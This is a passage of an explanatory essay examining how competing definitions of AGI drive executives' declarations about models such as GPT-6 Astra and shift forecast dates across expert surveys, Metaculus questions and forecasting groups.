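AI's scores also depend heavily on the kind of work being tested. In February 2026, the best score was about 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. Both compare AI's output with a professional's, but most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while many in the Remote Labor Index involve images, video and 3D models, on which AI has done less well. The gap is therefore partly between text and other media, not only between exams and work.

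Many failures also happened because agents couldn't check their own work. An architect can see at once that a house looks different in two drawings. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

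AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of the projects doesn't explain its low scores. It can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but still couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

### What the leaders have declared

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. Around the same time, Kahn notes, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". By August he was calling it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. A few months later he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a different goal, to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

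Also in 2025, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said that a machine is AGI if it can do the sorts of "cognitive things" that people can usually do. He called this the natural minimum. His definition is based on thinking rather than earnings. The following March, he and his colleagues published ten faculties that they used to try to specify which cognitive things and which people he means.

That same month, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang when an AI could do Huang's job, which Fridman described as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must be worth a billion "forever". According to TechSpot (2026), Huang was imagining that someone's AI agents might create a social app that succeeded instantly and then faded. He also said that "the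 odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is zero percent."

The two statements are consistent, because a company can be worth a billion dollars for a few months without becoming another Nvidia. But the definition is both too easy, since a lucky app could meet it, and too hard, since hardly any human has built a billion-dollar company. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed an easier test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, but it has the same basic problem.

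AI has not clearly met Fridman's definition either. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea remains hypothetical until someone builds such a business with only an AI model, or an agent does it alone. Huxiu describes a much smaller attempt, a San Francisco shop run by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

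In April, the day before the new Microsoft contract, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which repeats OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI. According to Huxiu, Altman told TIME in late August that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, but that he expected to have an internal system by the end of the year he would be willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at about the same time that the company was 80% of the way there.

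When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later regard the model as the first AGI. Asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept connected with the company's mission. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Pachocki described Astra more modestly, as the automated research intern he had wanted.

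Three days later, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. He didn't define AGI this time, though he had said in 2024 that engineers need to know the definition of success. Information Age reported that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Huxiu argues that this disagreement is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because crossing a real threshold would end the argument. But people with different definitions could know everything about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

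Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" because he thinks it sounds too much like science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, a much higher standard than matching one ordinary person. LeCun's standard includes design as well as ability, since he thinks a system needs a model of the world that it can use to plan.

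### The evidence for the September declarations

Brockman gave particular weight to Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than any person. This matters under an economic definition because so much paid work happens on a computer. But Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. These results are impressive, but a company would be unlikely to keep an employee who got more than half of its routine workflows wrong.

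On 10 September the AGI Society published an assessment of both declarations. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Since no test of AGI is generally accepted, the society checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests, including the Turing test and Nilsson's employment test. Astra had strong results on several, but nobody had tried it on some of the others. The society's only evidence on the Turing test came from earlier GPT models.

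Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such a failure would count against AGI only if the missing ability mattered. An adult who can't whistle still has general intelligence, but being unable to remember yesterday is a serious disability. Johnson raises the more basic objection that no one can establish that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by.

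### What the sellers gain

Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that Astra was trained on, and Huang's post mentioned that there were 100,000 of them. In March, a few days before the Fridman interview appeared, Huang said on another podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of AI output. Much of that spending would end up paying for chips like Nvidia's. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in people believing that its new model is the first AGI.

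Nvidia's shares, though, fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's September post and by 0.3% after his March remarks. The companies most dependent on OpenAI gained instead, including CoreWeave, which rose by 15%. Luria attributed those gains to the quality of the model. One day's prices give no sign that Huang's declaration made Nvidia more valuable, but they can't rule out a longer-term benefit.

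Incentives can also work in the opposite direction. Under the old contract, Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI declared AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that the same company might call AGI close when raising money and distant when trying to avoid regulation. A declaration can be true even if the speaker profits from it, but the profit is a reason to ask for independent evidence. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and didn't conclude that it was AGI.

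### Whether interest rates would reveal AGI

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. A standard formula in economics is

r = ρ + θ × g

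Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect, and θ (theta) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb, that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates, corresponds to θ = 1. If Altman and Amodei are right that AI could raise growth to 10% or more, real rates should be near 10%.

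Share prices are a worse signal, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 now at a real rate of 2%, but only $39 at 10%. A company's profits in ten years would have to more than double to be worth the same today, so AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centres. But they remain far below 10%, and Astra's release barely moved them. He also cites a study by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. This suggests that investors had expected more.

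Halperin's argument is good evidence about what investors believe, and they have money at stake. But investors can be wrong, and they are betting on growth rather than on intelligence. A machine could match the breadth and level of human thinking and still add little to growth for years if it was expensive to run or companies were slow to adopt it. Low interest rates are therefore much stronger evidence against an imminent economic transformation than against AGI.

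### Criteria for judging a declaration

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to check whether a definition of AGI is good enough to settle a public claim. It gets a rating of low, partial or high on each of five questions:

1. Is there a test whose outcome competent people would agree on?
2. Does the definition require breadth, using a range of subjects fixed in advance or tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
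3. Does it say whether the system has to set its own goals?
4. Does it say exactly what the system has to match, such as a typical adult or an expert?
5. Will the standard mean the same thing later, or can someone change it after seeing the results?

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the answers into a total, because a definition's technical strength could then hide a conflict of interest.

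OpenAI's charter rates "partial" on all five questions. For example, it compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which jobs, what quality of work or how much supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition rates "high" for its test, breadth and standard of comparison. No definition rates "high" on all five questions.

Aguilera Briones assigned all the ratings alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ones. The questions are still useful for comparing the leaders' declarations. Fridman's definition gives a fairly clear test, the value of a company, but it requires little breadth and doesn't specify how long the value has to last. The September declarations can't be rated because Brockman and Huang didn't offer a definition.

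The audit also shows what OpenAI and Microsoft gave up in April 2026 when they dropped the expert panel from their contract. The panel would have given any declaration by OpenAI an outside check, although the public didn't know what definition it would use. By the time Brockman spoke of an AGI era, the contract no longer required anyone to verify such a claim.

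## How the definition moves the forecast date

A definition of AGI sets a threshold, and a forecast is a guess about when AI will cross it. Two people can agree on how fast AI is improving and still give different dates if one sets a higher threshold or combines the separate abilities differently.

### From a threshold to a date

If AGI has to pass every human test, it arrives on the day it passes the last one:

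date of AGI = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

Here T₁ is the date AI first passes test 1, and so on up to test n. If AI passes 99 tests in 2027 and the hundredth in 2045, AGI arrives in 2045.

Suppose there are ten tests, and AI has a 90% chance of passing each of them by 2029. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes all ten by then is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

But if anything that stops AI from passing one test would stop it from passing all of them, the chance of passing them all is 90%. Written exams are probably closer to this case, because a model that improves on one usually improves on the others. A road test and a surgical practical also depend on robots, which could lag behind the models. So someone can be confident that AI will pass each test on a list and still expect it not to pass them all in time.

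Allowing a few failures makes passing much more likely. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten, a 74% chance of passing at least nine, and a 93% chance of passing at least eight. A rule like Marcus and Brundage's, which requires eight tasks out of ten, can therefore give a much earlier date than a rule that requires all ten of the same tasks.

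The forecast date also depends on whether the definition lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 80, 70 and 30 out of 100 on three abilities, and each score rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100.

| Years from now | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
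| 3 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 87 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93 | 80 |

Two forecasters agree on every number in the table but expect AGI at different times because they define it differently. One defines it as an average score of 80 and expects it in two years, while the other requires at least 80 on every ability and expects it in five.

### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

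*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question, answered by 1,714 people, was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, answered by 774, was when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people.

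Respondents to both versions were told to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
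| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. The second event should therefore not come later than the first, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons:

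- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of those who answered the other question may have allowed for a war or some other disaster.
- People who got the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go.
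- "Occupation" may suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does.
- Some people may have dated the moment when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction.

The second reason fits the fact that the date for "every task" depends on the hardest case. Only one of the two groups had just been asked to think of such a case. Someone who reads "every task" without an example may picture AI improving in general and forget the hardest tasks. This survey doesn't show how much of the gap this explains, but researchers could find out by asking one group to name the last task a machine will learn before asking about all tasks.

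How the survey asked for a date also made a large difference. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Both groups were given the same definition, so a gap of a decade or two between surveys may have nothing to do with definitions.

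The gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in a similar survey before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports forecasts from 352 machine learning researchers, which gave a 50% chance of fully automating labour within 122 years. Grace and colleagues put the corresponding date for all tasks in that survey at 2061, which was then 45 years away.

A small increase in the share of human work that AI must be able to automate can delay the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences how many of the tasks humans are paid to do could be automated by AI. The median answer was 21.5% at the time. Respondents expected a 50% chance of this share reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

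These forecasts are now out of date. In the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, within about three years. The surveys are still good evidence of how strongly people's answers depend on a question's wording, but they are not a sound basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

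### A more exact question in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

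1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Under this definition, AGI arrives only when a system meets the standard in every occupation, but the system can fail at the hardest tenth of the tasks in each one. Leaving out physical work probably makes the date years earlier, and the limit on cost may make it later. The standard is the performance of professionals in 2025, so it won't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

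The panel didn't forecast AGI directly, either. It forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

The experts' forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so quoting the date without that condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it would pass 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but it shows that the condition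 can move the date by about seven years.

The experts' forecast of 2050 is later than the 2047 forecast from the 2023 survey, even though the 2023 question also covered physical tasks and should have been harder to satisfy. The two forecasts came from different people answering different forms of the question, so they don't show that researchers have become more pessimistic.

### Two sets of criteria on Metaculus

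Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when the event has happened. Anthony (2020) posed the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduce the criteria for the harder one.

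| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list | At least some people could do everything on the list |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
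| Language or knowledge | Get 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Get 90% on average across the subjects in MMLU |
| Maths or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
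| One system for everything | Yes | Yes |
| Median date, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The harder criteria add about three years to the forecast. Most of this delay probably comes from the two-hour conversation and the model car, since today's models should have little trouble with MMLU. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test, but that was far easier than two hours with judges who know what to ask.

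Another condition may explain why Metaculus users don't expect the "weakly general" system until 2027, although many school students could meet most of the criteria. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably been trained on more than that, so it could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Developers have little reason to build a new model just to satisfy this rule. If forecasters are taking this into account, their date depends partly on when they think a developer will choose to build one.

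Versions of the "general" question also differ on whether they require a minimum score in addition to an average. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test and 90% on average, while the version that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 requires only the average. A model that excelled in most subjects but scored below 75% in one would fail the first version but could pass the second.

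According to Manifold, the question about "general" AI resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria. It can also resolve without a demonstration, if the developers credibly state that their system could meet them or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides that it does. Brockman's talk of an AGI era wouldn't resolve the question, because he didn't say that GPT-6 Astra could assemble the car.

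In October 2025, the median forecasts were October 2027 for "weakly general" AI and June 2033 for "general" AI. By the second half of 2026, the first had moved only about six weeks earlier, while the second had moved by more than two and a half years. By mid-November, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 15 April 2030. Apart from any small edits to the criteria, these changes come from new evidence about AI.

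Forecasters' uncertainty about the date of each event is also larger than the gap between the medians. The Metaculus range for "general" AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, which is over eight years, while the medians for the two definitions are three years apart.

### Recent forecasts and their events

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. A company that had one would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. The update also forecasts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

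In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) summarises a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures forecast, and Ege Erdil. Patel gives his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who defines the event he is forecasting by what a system could do to a government.

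Shane Legg has for years given even odds that what he calls "minimal AGI" will exist by 2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2024 | AI does well on every human test | Within about five years, so by March 2029 |
| Legg | An AI can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year of November 2026, without a slowdown |
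| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
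| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same event | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |

Passing written exams is much easier than outperforming strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. The same person could believe that AI will pass every exam by 2029 and that it won't replace those professionals until 2050. So the earlier dates from Huang and Legg don't by themselves show that they are more optimistic than the institute's experts.

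Huang's date for AGI moved to the present when the definition changed from passing exams to creating a billion-dollar company. Basil Halperin told Roytburg that, by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance, which put the arrival of AGI in the past. Arrival was still in the future under definitions based on learning efficiency or a full profile of mental abilities. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

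### Disagreement about words and about progress

We can measure a definition's effect on forecasts by asking similar groups about different events, as the 2023 survey did, and we can find out whether people disagree about progress by asking different people about the same event.

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the same event, and one gave it a probability of about 20% while the other gave it over 50%. They disagree about how likely AI is to speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion of progress. A better definition of AGI wouldn't resolve this, because they already agree on what they are forecasting.

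The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a fixed set of tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Because all three groups were forecasting the same measure, the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public can't come from different ideas of what intelligence is.

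In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. "Nobel-level" isn't an exact standard, so some respondents may have had different discoveries in mind, but a 52-point gap is hard to explain without a real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. Anthropic's staff know the technology better than most people, though they also have reasons to believe in their employer's success.

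The forecasts in the table disagree about progress too. A system that was better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also outperform strong professionals at non-physical work. It would therefore meet the institute's definition unless, for example, it was too expensive, nobody could buy it or the panel refused to accept it. Lifland and colleagues give this harder achievement a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The institute's experts give the easier one only about a 20% chance by 2039, which is their 80% chance that it happens this century multiplied by 25%. If the two groups agreed about progress, the harder achievement would have the lower probability.

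The popular explanation that early dates come from low bars doesn't fit the AI Futures Project, which has one of the highest bars in the table and one of the earliest dates. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify this with a much lower bar than "any intellectual task that a human can" do. It blames them for misleading students who give up on a field of study and executives who decide what to invest in. That complaint does fit a definition like the billion-dollar app.

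Part of the disagreement arises because people made their forecasts at different times. The institute finished its survey in May, and Lifland and colleagues published theirs in November. In August, Kokotajlo had still given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and its guess that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Earlier in the year, Patel had also expected superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade".

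The institute's experts may well be underestimating the pace of progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But the AI Futures Project has overestimated the pace. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares events with the group's 2025 scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later updated to about 75%. A date between the two groups' forecasts seems more likely than either.

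### Whether fast progress makes definitions unimportant

The faster AI improves, the less time passes between crossing a low threshold and a high one. In the example with three abilities, the two definitions gave dates three years apart. If every ability improved by 20 points a year instead of 10, the average would reach 80 after one year and the lowest score would reach it after two and a half, so the gap would halve to a year and a half. At 100 points a year, the gap would be less than four months.

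The recent forecasts support this to some extent. The gap between the two Metaculus medians shrank from five years and eight months to three years and two months as forecasters came to expect faster progress. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a chance of up to 65% that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. For someone who agrees with them, the choice of which of these to call AGI may make little difference to the forecast date.

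But fast progress brings the dates together only if the slowest ability speeds up too. If abilities A and B improve by 20 points a year and ability C by only 5, the average still reaches 80 after two years, as in the original example, but the lowest score takes ten. The gap between the two definitions grows from three years to eight, even though overall progress is faster than before.

The forecast date also depends on whether the definition requires adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) took seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a definition based on what AI can do and one based on the jobs it has taken over could give dates many years apart, however fast the models improve.

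Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a term like "AGI" naturally gets vaguer as the threshold comes closer. A driver 300 miles from London doesn't need to decide whether the city begins at the orbital motorway or at Trafalgar Square, but the difference matters to someone ten miles away. This explains well why people argued over GPT-6 Astra but not over the chatbots of 2015. Arguments about the definition are therefore weak evidence that AGI is still far off.

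A forecast can depend heavily on wording even when the event is distant. In 2016, surveyed researchers thought human-level AI was decades away, yet they gave dates 77 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same thing. Vagueness near the threshold can't explain that gap.

### Forecasting named capabilities

Forecasters could avoid the word "AGI" and predict particular capabilities instead. Erdil, for example, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. People who disagree about whether such a machine would be intelligent should be able to agree on whether it can do these things.

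This lets forecasters learn from their mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so about a year later. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but a series of them would show that the experts consistently underestimated the speed of progress.

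Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic: what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, extrapolated from existing trends, were also too slow. Scoring these groups on forecasts of "AGI" would have required first agreeing on a definition of the term.

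Even an event with a precise-sounding name can be hard to verify. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. A company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option a company would prefer.

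In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a related difficulty in predicting when the automated coder will arrive. They had tried to use METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, but it was unclear how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to know but harder to measure.

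Developers can also train a model for a named capability, just as they can for an exam, so a machine that folds laundry and beats every game on Steam may still be unable to run a shop. Separate forecast dates for each capability don't show whether one system will have all of them.

Forecasters can deal with this by giving both a date for each capability and the probability that a single system will have all of them by a certain year, including some that judges choose only after the developers have finished training it. Two forecasters who gave each of ten capabilities a 90% chance by 2029 could then disagree openly about whether the chance of one system having all ten was closer to 35% or to 90%.
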